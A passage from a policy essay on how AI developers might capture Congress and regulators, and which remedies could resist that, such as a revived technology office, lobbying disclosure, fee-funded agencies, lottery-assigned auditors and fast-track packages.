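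That trust took most of a decade to build. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels. In 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense. Staff who could resist the Pentagon could probably have resisted a company. It is harder to say whether their reports made laws less favorable to industry, because the committees that asked for reports may already have been the most skeptical of lobbyists.

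Transformer attributes the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment to Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government, while the Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand from members. Both explanations may be right. The office wrote its reports at the request of committee chairs, and those in the House had all been Democrats for 40 years. When Republicans took over in 1995, few of them had much reason to defend the office.

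On October 29, 2026, Obernolte and four Democrats introduced a bill to reopen the office under a new name. The bill would let any member ask for technical help without the board's approval and require the office to answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. These changes should win the office more support. But quick answers leave less time for outside review, and an aide with only a week to prepare would still need the lobbyist's memo.

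The bill specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent request at $6 million. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, and Hammond's colleague Zach Graves thinks a replacement would need closer to $100 million. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in 2025.

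Companies could still influence the new office through its staff. The bill would let it borrow experts from industry for up to a year, with measures against conflicts of interest, but an engineer who plans to return to a developer may avoid offending that company. Developers could also withhold test results, which a committee can subpoena only if it knows they exist. The 1972 act barred the office from running its own laboratories or test facilities, so unless Congress lifts that ban, its staff would depend on tests done by developers or by CAISI.

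Congress also gets technical advice from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Its technology assessment team began in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old Office of Technology Assessment.

More staff would let members' offices do more of their own work on AI. In the earlier example of a legislative subsidy, an office had 100 staff hours a week, and the lobbyist did 10 of its 11 hours of AI work. If the office had 200 staff hours and still gave a tenth of its total time, including the lobbyist's, to AI, it would do 21 hours of AI work, and the lobbyist's share would fall from 91% to 48%. An aide who has spent 11 hours on a bill is more likely to notice a missing definition than one who has spent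 an hour. But she may also like the lobbyist's clause, and expertise doesn't protect the public from a legislator who understands a loophole and wants it.

Better pay might keep such aides from leaving to become lobbyists. In 2021 Speaker Nancy Pelosi raised the limit on House staff salaries to $199,300, but AI companies can pay far more. Outside programs such as the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices. Critics complain that these fellowships too often have links to the tech industry, which would let companies help choose the experts meant to check their claims.

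### One AI committee or several

Congress could instead concentrate its expertise in one committee. In a November letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, suggested a select committee on AI that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees". One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, said he wanted a joint committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also calls for a joint committee. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected the other candidate, Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

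Leaders of the existing committees have been less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Ted Cruz, the departing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from committees like his "makes no sense". In the House, Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to chair the House science committee, has named AI as one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. On December 4 the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

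Turf wars may protect the public by accident. Lobbyists can concentrate on a single committee, and its members may become attached to the technology, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. But several committees can help a company too, depending on whether a bill needs approval from all of them or from any one. Suppose that in each committee developers have a 30% chance of stopping a safety bill and a 60% chance of getting a weak bill of their own approved, and that the committees decide independently. (These figures are invented.)

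| | Developers stop a safety bill | Developers get a weak bill to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| One committee | 30% | 60% |
| Three committees, all of which must approve | 66% | 22% |
| Three committees, any of which can send a bill to the floor | 3% | 94% |

A company that wants no law would prefer that three committees all have to approve a bill. If any one committee can send a bill to the full chamber, companies would struggle to bury a safety bill, but the chamber will probably also have to consider a weak one. House rules give the Speaker some control over this, since the Speaker can refer a bill to several committees and set deadlines for the secondary ones.

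A chamber can also create a committee that holds hearings but can't write bills, as the House did for climate change from 2019 to 2022. Lobbyists would gain less from capturing such a committee, though it could still give them a friendly platform.

Who sits on a legislature's AI bodies matters as much as how those bodies are designed. In December 2025 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a commission to build expertise on AI "in partnership with the innovation community" (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). Sludge's *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) and the Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission Jan 26* (2026) both objected to its members' ties to large technology companies. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of House members, plans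 to assess AI accidents partly through members' contacts in industry, so its first account of an accident could come from the company responsible.

After the midterms, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. A candidate can't really refuse this money, because a super PAC spends it without her consent. If leaders rejected everyone a super PAC had supported, it could keep a critic from becoming chair by running ads in her favor. The advocacy groups may also not be neutral. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has been led by Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First.

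House Democrats are considering term limits for committee leaders, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026). House Republicans already limit theirs to three terms. Lobbyists gain less from knowing a chair who must soon step down, but a new chair has had less time to learn the subject and may rely on lobbyists more.

### Making companies name the clause they want

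Federal lobbyists already report their topics and contacts every quarter. Congress could also make them name the provision they wanted changed and the wording they proposed. Anthropic's published letter on SB 1047 was similarly specific. Under such a rule, a company could not praise a bill in public while quietly asking for a higher damage threshold. Colorado already makes lobbyists report whether they support, oppose or want to amend a bill, but not which clause they want to change.

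Lobbying reports would have to come much faster. On the federal timetable, a company that asked for a clause on July 23, 2024 would not have had to disclose the request until October 20. By then California's legislature had amended and passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom had vetoed it.

Companies could also keep some of their lobbying out of the reports. Federal law doesn't count someone as a lobbyist for a client if she spends less than 20% of her time for that client lobbying. Ten advisers who work 500 hours a quarter for one developer could each spend 95 of those hours lobbying without appearing in its report. A stricter definition of a lobbyist would help only if the government enforced it, and Gause and Lorenz describe enforcement of the current law as weak.

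A committee could also publish each draft of a bill with a note of who supplied each change. This would reveal the source of wording sent in writing, but a lobbyist could make the request by phone, and a friendly legislator could present the change as her own idea.

A legislature can also hold a whole inquiry in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize the nine private AI forums that Schumer organized when he was last majority leader. Technology executives spoke to senators there, and the Senate released no full record. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy helped stall AI legislation, whereas Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Openness also has a drawback, since a lobbyist who can watch members vote on each clause can check who kept a promise.

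### Limits on election spending

Limits on super PACs might make legislators less afraid to sponsor a bill that AI companies dislike. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court allowed limits on donations to candidates, because a politician might give a large donor something in return, but struck down limits on spending made independently of a candidate. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it extended that protection to corporations. A federal appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending doesn't corrupt politicians, donations that pay for it don't either. That ruling made super PACs possible.

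In 2024 Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs, and a federal judge blocked it the next year. Under that limit, Leading the Future would have needed 5,000 donors to replace either of the $25 million donations it received from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. But even if the courts allowed such a limit, rich donors could still buy advertisements themselves, which *Buckley* protects.

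Limits might also do less good than their supporters hope. Ansolabehere and colleagues found little link between contributions and votes, and in 2026 the groups that wanted stricter AI rules seem to have spent more than their opponents, so a limit would have restricted them more.

### Asking a sample of the public

A citizens' assembly gives a question to people lobbyists have had no chance to build relationships with. Organizers choose the members partly by lot, so that they roughly resemble the population, and the members hear witnesses before voting on recommendations. They have no campaigns to fund and few of them will ever work in the industry, so donations and job offers lose most of their power.

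In 2016, the South Australian government convened a citizens' jury of about 350 residents to help settle a question of acceptable risk. A royal commission had recommended that the state pursue a plan to store other countries' spent nuclear fuel, and estimated that profits could exceed A$100 billion over the life of the project. The jury considered the plan over six days, and two thirds of its members opposed it under any circumstances. Many doubted the financial estimates or did not trust the government to run the project, and many thought it needed the consent of Aboriginal landowners. The opposition party then came out against the plan, and the government dropped it in 2017.

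The jury went against both an official inquiry and the promise of a great deal of money, which a captured body probably would not have done. A fluke is also unlikely, because a random sample of 350 should fall within about five percentage points of the whole public 19 times in 20. The jurors were not a purely random sample, though, since people willing to spend six days on nuclear policy may differ from those who aren't.

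A citizens' assembly on AI could choose between limiting the yearly chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, after hearing which models each limit would delay or lead developers to abandon. Ordinary people can judge how many expected deaths are worth accepting for a benefit, but most could not tell whether a developer's tests were hard enough. Companies would therefore try to influence the choice of witnesses and the briefing papers, which organizers would need company data to write. If the assembly still chose the stricter limit, companies could ask Congress to adopt it with a definition of harm that excluded most of the danger.

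### Which remedies need a new law

| Remedy | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Term limits for committee leaders; refusing chairs to members with industry backing | A party's own members or leaders |
| A select committee; published drafts with their authors | One chamber's rules or a resolution |
| A joint committee | A resolution of both chambers, without the president |
| Higher limits on House staff pay | An order by the Speaker, though larger staff budgets need a spending law |
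| A revived technology office; a larger GAO team | A spending law, plus a statute to change the office's powers |
| Lobbying reports that name the clause sought | A statute |
| A citizens' assembly | An invitation from Congress if it only advises; a constitutional amendment if it binds |
| A cap on donations to super PACs | A statute, and courts willing to uphold it |
| A cap on independent spending | A constitutional amendment, or a Supreme Court that overrules its precedents |

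Trump can veto the statutes, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They have more freedom to change Congress's own rules. The House will settle its select committees in the rules package it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats will hold 56 seats and would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster of a resolution creating a new committee.

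A constitutional amendment requires two thirds of both chambers and the approval of 38 states. In 2014 a proposal to allow limits on election spending got 54 votes in the Senate and failed to advance.

House rules expire every two years, and a new majority can drop any of them. A statute is only somewhat safer. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding, without repealing the 1972 law that created it.

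## What would make an agency harder to capture?

Congress can cripple an agency by ending its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. The usual advice for protecting an agency is for Congress to make it "independent" by barring the president from firing its heads without a good reason. In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued that lawyers had focused on this protection and neglected others that matter at least as much when the pressure on an agency comes mostly from one side. She looked at where an agency gets its money, who may work there and where they may go next, how it shares power with other agencies and the states, and whether it can collect and publish information that voters would care about.

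### After Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and he claimed none of these. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts that Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, won in a lower court because the Supreme Court had upheld the same law in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*.

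On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Trump and overturned the old precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president may fire his subordinates at will, and that the commission exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues on behalf of the United States. An AI agency that could set and enforce a limit on risk would do at least one of these things. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the dissent counted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, while the Court seemed to leave room to exempt the Federal Reserve.

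The case was about firing, so tools that don't depend on a leader being protected from it should still be lawful, though someone may challenge them later.

| Tool | How it limits capture | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from firing | The head can refuse a favor that the White House wants for a company | Gone for almost any agency that regulates |
| Seats for both parties | A minority member can dissent in public | Weak, since the president can fire the minority |
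| Funding outside the yearly budget | Companies can't lobby Congress to cut it | Probably safe. In 2024 the Court upheld this kind of funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Required qualifications and limits on later jobs | The president has fewer loyalists to choose from, and officials have less to gain from pleasing a company | Probably safe |
| Power to demand and publish information | Companies can't keep the facts to themselves | Lawful, but the president can fire a head who uses it |
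| Enforcement by the states | A company has to influence many enforcers instead of one | Unaffected, unless Congress overrides the states |

Protection from firing was never as strong as it looked. Barkow cites research showing that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of 20 months to get a majority from their own party on independent commissions, which then generally followed the president's priorities. The protection therefore delayed presidential control and kept a few dissenters on the commissions. Those dissenters were useful because a public objection from inside a commission can alert Congress and reporters to a decision they would otherwise have missed.

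Still, a developer that fails to persuade an agency's head can now ask the White House to replace her. Barkow also doubted that White House review of rules protects agencies from capture. Presidents need money and votes, which organized industries can supply, and the review is less open than the agency's own procedure.

### Separating safety from promotion

An agency that must both help an industry and protect the public from it will tend to favor the first job, as the Atomic Energy Commission often did before Congress split it up in 1974. Barkow attributes this partly to what officials can measure. The Forest Service had to produce timber and conserve forests, and timber is much easier to count. An AI agency could count the models released under its oversight but not the attacks it had prevented.

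Separating regulation from promotion mainly reduces officials' own enthusiasm for the industry and the pressure that comes with a mandate to help business. By this standard CAISI is in the wrong place, since the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business. Moving the unit would accomplish little if Commerce could still veto its decisions. Barkow warns that an agency's protections become meaningless if a less protected agency can veto what it does. Even a duty to consult another agency can help industry, because that agency can tip off companies before a rule is public.

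In the 1950s, Senator Anderson's staff gave the main argument against separating regulation from promotion, which was that few qualified people would want purely regulatory jobs. The same may be true of AI engineers. Separation also may not last. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. This falls far short of ordering the agency to promote reactors, but it is a move in that direction.

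### Testers who can check for themselves

To check what developers tell it, an agency needs skilled people, access to the models and enough computing power to test them. If it lacks one of the three, it gets much less out of the other two.

Ordinary federal pay scales stop at around $200,000 a year, far below what a leading developer offers. Congress has made exceptions. A 2016 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pay some scientists as much as the president's $400,000 salary, and members of the board that oversees company auditors earn more than the securities commissioners who supervise them. Paying fifty AI testers $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. That salary would keep some people who would otherwise leave, though probably not those with offers in the millions.

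A law requiring developers to submit every model above a certain size before release would remove the threat of withdrawal. The company in the earlier example would have to hand over the two failing models it held back. The law should also cover models a company uses only internally, or the worst ones might never reach the testers. The EU's AI Office can demand similar access, but the fines behind that power are too recent to show what compulsory access achieves. The main drawbacks are delay and the risk of theft, which rises with each new place that holds a model.

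An agency that can't pay for the computing power to test models itself has to use the developer's figures or the developer's machines. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial cost $5 in computing (an invented figure), checking one dangerous task would cost $150,000, and checking a hundred would cost $15 million for a single model. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in government, and suggest fully funding CAISI's parent institute as one way to rely less on industry. One of the experts they interviewed also wanted public investment in AI infrastructure.

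Drug regulation goes further, because a company must run experiments that satisfy the agency and get its approval before selling a drug. The company therefore depends on the agency, the reverse of CAISI's relationship with AI companies. Daniel Carpenter, the capture scholar, and Carson Ezell, one of Wei's co-authors, considered this model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and concluded that simply copying it would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define when many companies help build and deploy a system. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some harms, which may spread well beyond the product's users. They suggest that regulators first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods. That is sensible, but a regulator that spends years learning will be relying on developers' tests in the meantime.

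### Letting the industry pay

An agency that depends on yearly appropriations is vulnerable to any company with allies on the committee that sets its budget. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can send its budget request straight to Congress, but Barkow notes that it still went decades without an increase. Fees paid by the regulated companies remove that weakness. If developers submitted 30 frontier models a year and paid $5 million for each, the fees would raise $150 million, 15 times CAISI's current budget.

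The best-studied example is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million to have the FDA review a typical new drug, plus yearly fees for drugs on the market. These fees cover about two thirds of the review program's cost. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines, such as deciding most standard applications within ten months. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates these commitments with the drug industry.

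*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found that the fees drug companies pay the FDA cut approval times well beyond the existing trend, with no statistically significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Another team that included Berndt estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

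The deadlines look worse than the fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a severe warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and the team corrected some of it but stood by the conclusion. Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that safety problems after approval were about 1.9 times as frequent among those approved close to a deadline. Reviewers may have rushed, or the drugs that took until the deadline may have been the doubtful ones to begin with.

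Patients also wanted faster reviews, so this doesn't show capture, but it does show how fees meant to limit industry influence can restore it. An agency whose staffing depends on the next fee renewal has reason to keep the companies that pay the fees content, and those companies help write its targets. The trade-off would also be less favorable for AI, because people who take a drug get both the benefit and most of the risk, while a catastrophe caused by a model would mostly hurt people who never used it.

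Congress could collect money from developers without promising them anything in return. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a company with $20 billion in sales, whether or not the agency approved anything. Developers would also have to be unable to avoid the levy by switching regulators. American banks could choose between state and federal charters, and the federal banking agencies were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. Barkow describes how two of those agencies competed for banks by overriding state consumer protection laws, then largely ignored the federal ones.

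### Limits on the next job

A cooling-off period bars an official from certain work for some time after leaving government. It is meant to deter officials from doing favors for future employers, like the extra patents that examiners granted to firms that later hired them. The strictest versions prohibit the job itself. For example, a Federal Reserve governor who leaves before her term ends can't work for a member bank for two years. More often the law forbids only contact with the old agency. Former members of the auditing oversight board, for instance, can't practice before it for a year.

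Revolving door laws can drive away the people an agency needs. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared American states and found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. They were also less likely to take private jobs afterwards, so the laws seem to have worked as intended. Other differences between the states could explain these results.

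Banning officials from taking industry jobs after they leave would be especially expensive for AI specialists. Suppose an engineer could earn $2 million a year at a developer. A one-year ban on taking that job would cost her up to $2 million, so compensating her over four years of service would take up to an extra $500,000 a year. A ban on contacting the agency would cost her much less, because she could still build models. But it would also be less effective, because a developer could still hire her as a reward for past leniency. Evidence on securities lawyers suggests that some officials are tough because they hope to impress a future employer, so a ban on industry jobs might remove a good incentive along with the bad one.

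I think the better course for AI is a short ban on contact for everyone and a longer ban on employment for the few people who sign off on a model. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out a more basic problem, that government ethics offices often don't understand the jobs people hold at AI companies and so review their conflicts of interest less rigorously. Training those offices would cost very little.

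### A third party in the room

Cooperation between a regulator and a company produces better information than constant fighting, but it also produces the closeness that leads to capture. *Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) proposes tripartism as a way to keep the better information without that closeness. A public-interest group gets the same information as the regulator, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and has the same right to take the company to court. Other groups can compete to replace it, so a group that becomes too lenient with the company loses its place.

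In an AI agency, the group would see the test results and could object if officials let a developer skip a month of tests. Its presence would prevent private deals and the withholding of information. The agency would have to vet the group's members because they would learn how dangerous models work, and officials could use the vetting to exclude critics. Developers might also fund the group, as companies have funded charities that then commented in the companies' favor.

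Many American states already have something similar for electricity and gas prices. A government-funded public advocate argues for customers before the commission that sets the rates. Barkow cites studies finding that rates are lower where an advocate takes part. She contrasts this with the regional Federal Reserve banks, where some directors are supposed to represent the public but have mostly come from business. These directors all have other full-time jobs, and banks elect half of them. She concludes that an advocate needs a proper staff and that the industry should have no part in choosing the advocate.

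An advocate for AI safety would have a harder job than one for electricity customers, who all want lower bills. Some people would accept more risk for better medicine or cheaper software, and others would not. Congress could settle this by telling the advocate to argue only for caution, since developers will always argue for the other side.

Logging private contacts is a less expensive way to offset industry influence. Researchers could measure how much more often industry contacted the EPA about toxic air pollution only because the agency kept voluntary logs. The Federal Communications Commission requires people who lobby it in private about a pending rule to file a summary in the public record, usually within two business days, so opponents can respond. Disclosure won't stop a company from making a persuasive case, and it may make people speak less freely. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues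 interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence much, and one described dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible.

None of this helps when officials have come to see the world as developers do, a problem that many of Wei's interviewees thought targeted remedies could do little about. One modest idea, from a list of remedies by the Tobin Project, the research group behind Carpenter and Moss's book, is to appoint a "devil's advocate" inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view. Wei and colleagues also suggest hiring people from varied backgrounds and warning officials about the problem.

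States can act when the federal agency doesn't. The Securities and Exchange Commission knew about abusive trading in mutual funds but acted against it only after New York's attorney general sued. Barkow favors letting state attorneys general enforce federal law, because they belong to different parties and many win elections by suing companies. A developer would have to win over fifty of them, but it would also face fifty interpretations of the same rule unless the federal agency could intervene in their cases.

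### Who pays the auditor?

Private auditors could do some of the checking without a large agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers can choose whether to join, and those that meet a body's standards get protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Ball wants the bodies to compete over cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance, with safeguards to keep them from attracting developers by lowering their standards.

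Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, followed a similar plan. The original version would have let a developer certified by a licensed body use the certificate as a defense in court. Another California bill, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, would have auditors enroll with the state so that people could report misconduct. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers took up outside audits with SB 315, and Congress did the same with the FRONTIER Act.

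Competition among certifiers prevents one kind of capture, since no single body controls the whole industry. But the banks could choose their regulators too, and they chose the lenient ones. A certifier or auditor that a developer picks and pays also has few other potential clients. If five companies build frontier models, an auditor that gives one of them a failing result may lose a fifth of its market. Wei and colleagues note that auditors who attend the same events as developers can come to share their outlook.

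*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles. The true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a sample of their readings re-measured. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

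The same design could work for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and an agency would choose the auditor by lottery and repeat some of the tests. The lottery would help less if only two or three auditors were qualified and each had already worked for every developer. Auditors also can't fully replace government testers, who would need their own access to the models and computing power to check the auditors' work. A second pollution inspector can measure against a legal limit, but if each AI developer still wrote its own risk threshold, an honest auditor could confirm only that the company had kept to it.

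### Getting the reforms passed

Most of these remedies need a statute, and the companies they would restrain can lobby against it. Bagley (2010), replying to Barkow in *Agency Hygiene*, warned that her reforms might be politically infeasible for agencies that industry had already captured. He proposed an executive-branch body that would investigate capture and recommend changes, with a procedure to push Congress to act on the recommendations. In his bolder version, the executive would have to adopt them unless Congress formally objected.

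Under the bolder version, Congress's inertia would work against industry, because a company that now needs to stop a reform at only one of five veto points would instead have to get an objection through Congress. But after *Slaughter*, the president could fire the investigators, so their work would be least useful when a company exerted its influence through the White House.

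## Can a legislature and an agency be made to check each other?

Bagley's bolder proposal would let an executive body write reforms that took effect unless Congress objected. Other designs also divide a decision between Congress and an agency, or between two agencies, so that a company that has won over one still has to persuade the other. Whether this protects the public depends on what the company wants. If both bodies must agree to loosen a limit on AI risk, a developer that wants a looser limit has to persuade both. But if both must agree to tighten it, a developer can keep the current limit by persuading just one of them to refuse.

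### Two regulators who know different things

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give a formal argument for dividing regulation among several regulators. They assume that any regulator might hide what she learns in return for a reward, and find that such deals can be harder to strike when each regulator holds only part of the information.

Suppose one regulator knows that a developer's model failed a safety test. Hiding the failure is worth $100 million to the developer if the model can then go on sale, but only $40 million if a second regulator has found a security flaw that will delay the model anyway (these figures are invented). A single regulator who knew both the test result and whether there was a flaw could demand up to $100 million when there was none. A regulator who knows only the test result can't ask for more than $40 million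 if she wants to be sure the developer will accept, so a smaller reward from Congress is enough to get her to report the failure. This holds only if regulators avoid the risk of refusal, since one who accepts that risk might still ask for $100 million.

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) applies the idea to dangerous industries, with one body inspecting a company before any accident and another investigating afterwards. The argument relies on larger favors being disproportionately expensive to give. Suppose a favor worth $10 million to the inspector costs the company $15 million, one worth $20 million costs it $40 million, and an investigation follows half the time. If the inspector is also the investigator, the company can promise her the $10 million favor whatever happens, at a cost of $15 million. If a separate investigator would discover the favor, the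 company can give it only when there is no investigation. It then has to promise her the $20 million favor to give her the same value on average, which raises its average cost to $20 million.

Canada's transport department used to investigate crashes as well as set aviation safety standards and license airlines, until the government created a separate board for the investigations. An AI law could similarly give model testing to one agency and accident investigation to another.

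Hiriart and colleagues assume that the two bodies don't make deals with each other. The nuclear case is discouraging on this point, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the same reactors, and the committee relied on the agency to tell it about safety problems. To avoid that dependence, a second body would need its own power to demand records from developers.

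Theoretical work by Shleifer and Vishny reaches the opposite conclusion. In it, several officials who control the same company each demand a bribe, and together they take too much. Hiriart and colleagues reply that this argument is more convincing for countries with weak institutions, and that it ignores how a government would respond.

Governments can also undo a separation. The US Interior Department split its offshore drilling regulator into three agencies after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In April 2026, Ballotpedia reports, the department announced that it would recombine two of them, and the interior secretary promised clearer coordination and stronger oversight.

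### A minimum that the agency can only tighten

Congress could write a limit into a statute and let an agency tighten it but never loosen it. Suppose the law allows a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and the agency may tighten that to 1 in 10,000. The hypothetical developer from earlier has a 0.6 chance of winning a change at each veto point and a 0.3 chance of stopping one.

The developer can get a limit looser than 1 in 1,000 only from Congress, where it succeeds 8% of the time. If the agency could loosen the limit, the developer would go there instead and succeed 36% of the time. The developer can stop the agency from tightening the limit by winning at either of the agency's two points, which it does 51% of the time. That rate is no improvement on ordinary delegation, but if only Congress could tighten the limit, the developer would stop 83% of attempts.

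| Who can change the limit | Developer gets it loosened | Developer stops it from being tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Only Congress | 8% | 83% |
| Only the agency | 36% | 51% |
| The agency can tighten, and only Congress can loosen | 8% | 51% |

The design therefore makes a lax rule harder to get without making a protective one easier to block. But Congress has to pass the minimum first, and the developer has an 83% chance of stopping it. If the same party controls Congress and the White House, the developer's chances in Congress and at the agency will be closer, and the design's advantage will shrink.

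A captured agency could also leave the limit at the minimum forever, because it would have the power to tighten the limit but no duty to. And if the agency may reverse its own tightening, the developer gets the limit back to 1 in 1,000 in 36% of its attempts. Congress could forbid such reversals too, but the agency would then be unable to correct its mistakes, and a careful official might hesitate to tighten a limit she could never relax.

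In a close American example, a state has the power to tighten federal standards. According to Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers*, federal law has overridden state emission standards for new cars since 1967, with an exception for California. The EPA must grant California a waiver if the state reasonably finds that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones, unless the state doesn't need them or they conflict with another part of the law. Judging the standards as a whole avoids ranking them clause by clause. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia now follow at least some of California's standards.

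In 2025 Congress canceled three of these waivers. A statutory minimum can bind an agency but not a later Congress, which could also override the stricter state AI laws that the revised FRONTIER Act would preserve.

### A package that Congress can't amend

Congress has sometimes limited its own power to hand out favors. In the 1980s the Pentagon had more bases than it needed, but procedures that Congress had imposed made closing them so difficult that no major closure happened all decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. Each base had legislators ready to fight for its jobs, while the savings from closing it were spread over every taxpayer. In 1988 Congress turned to a bipartisan commission. The procedure it settled on in 1990 works like this:

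1. The Defense Department recommends bases to close.
2. An independent commission tours bases, holds public hearings and writes its own list.
3. The president accepts the whole list or sends it back to the commission.
4. The list takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution within 45 days rejecting all of it.
5. The department starts the closures within two years and finishes within six.

The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures* (2013) explains that the law fixes the wording of the resolution, limits debate and prohibits amendments. A senator therefore can't offer to save a colleague's base in return for help with her own. To save one base, she has to persuade both chambers to keep every base on the list, and then win two-thirds majorities in both if the president vetoes the resolution. She can still vote against the list and tell her voters so.

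Pentagon officials estimated that the first five rounds of military base closures saved $12 billion a year, Roll Call (2014) reported. The officials had a reason to estimate high because they wanted another round, but bases did close after a decade in which almost none had.

For AI, a commission could put the numerical limit, the definition of harm, the size threshold and the required tests in a single package. California's legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, and each round gave companies another chance to get a clause changed. Under the base-closure procedure, a developer that wanted to exclude deaths caused by criminals using its model would have to persuade the commission or get Congress to reject the entire package.

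The same procedure would protect a lax package just as well. Developers would try to influence who sat on the commission and what evidence it saw, and if they succeeded, safety advocates in Congress couldn't amend the result either. The commission would also have a harder job than the base-closure commission it is modeled on. Most people agreed that the Pentagon should stop paying for surplus bases, but people disagree about how much risk to accept from AI, and a package written for this year's AI systems would need replacing within a few years.

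### Congress reviews the agency's rules

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel agency rules. An agency sends each new rule to Congress, and members have 60 working days to introduce a resolution against it. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. If a rule is cancelled, the agency can't issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it.

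Congress used this power once before 2017, 16 times in 2017 and 2018, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025. President Trump signed 38 of those 42 resolutions, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Agencies have issued more than 109,000 rules since 1996, so Congress has canceled about one in 2,600.

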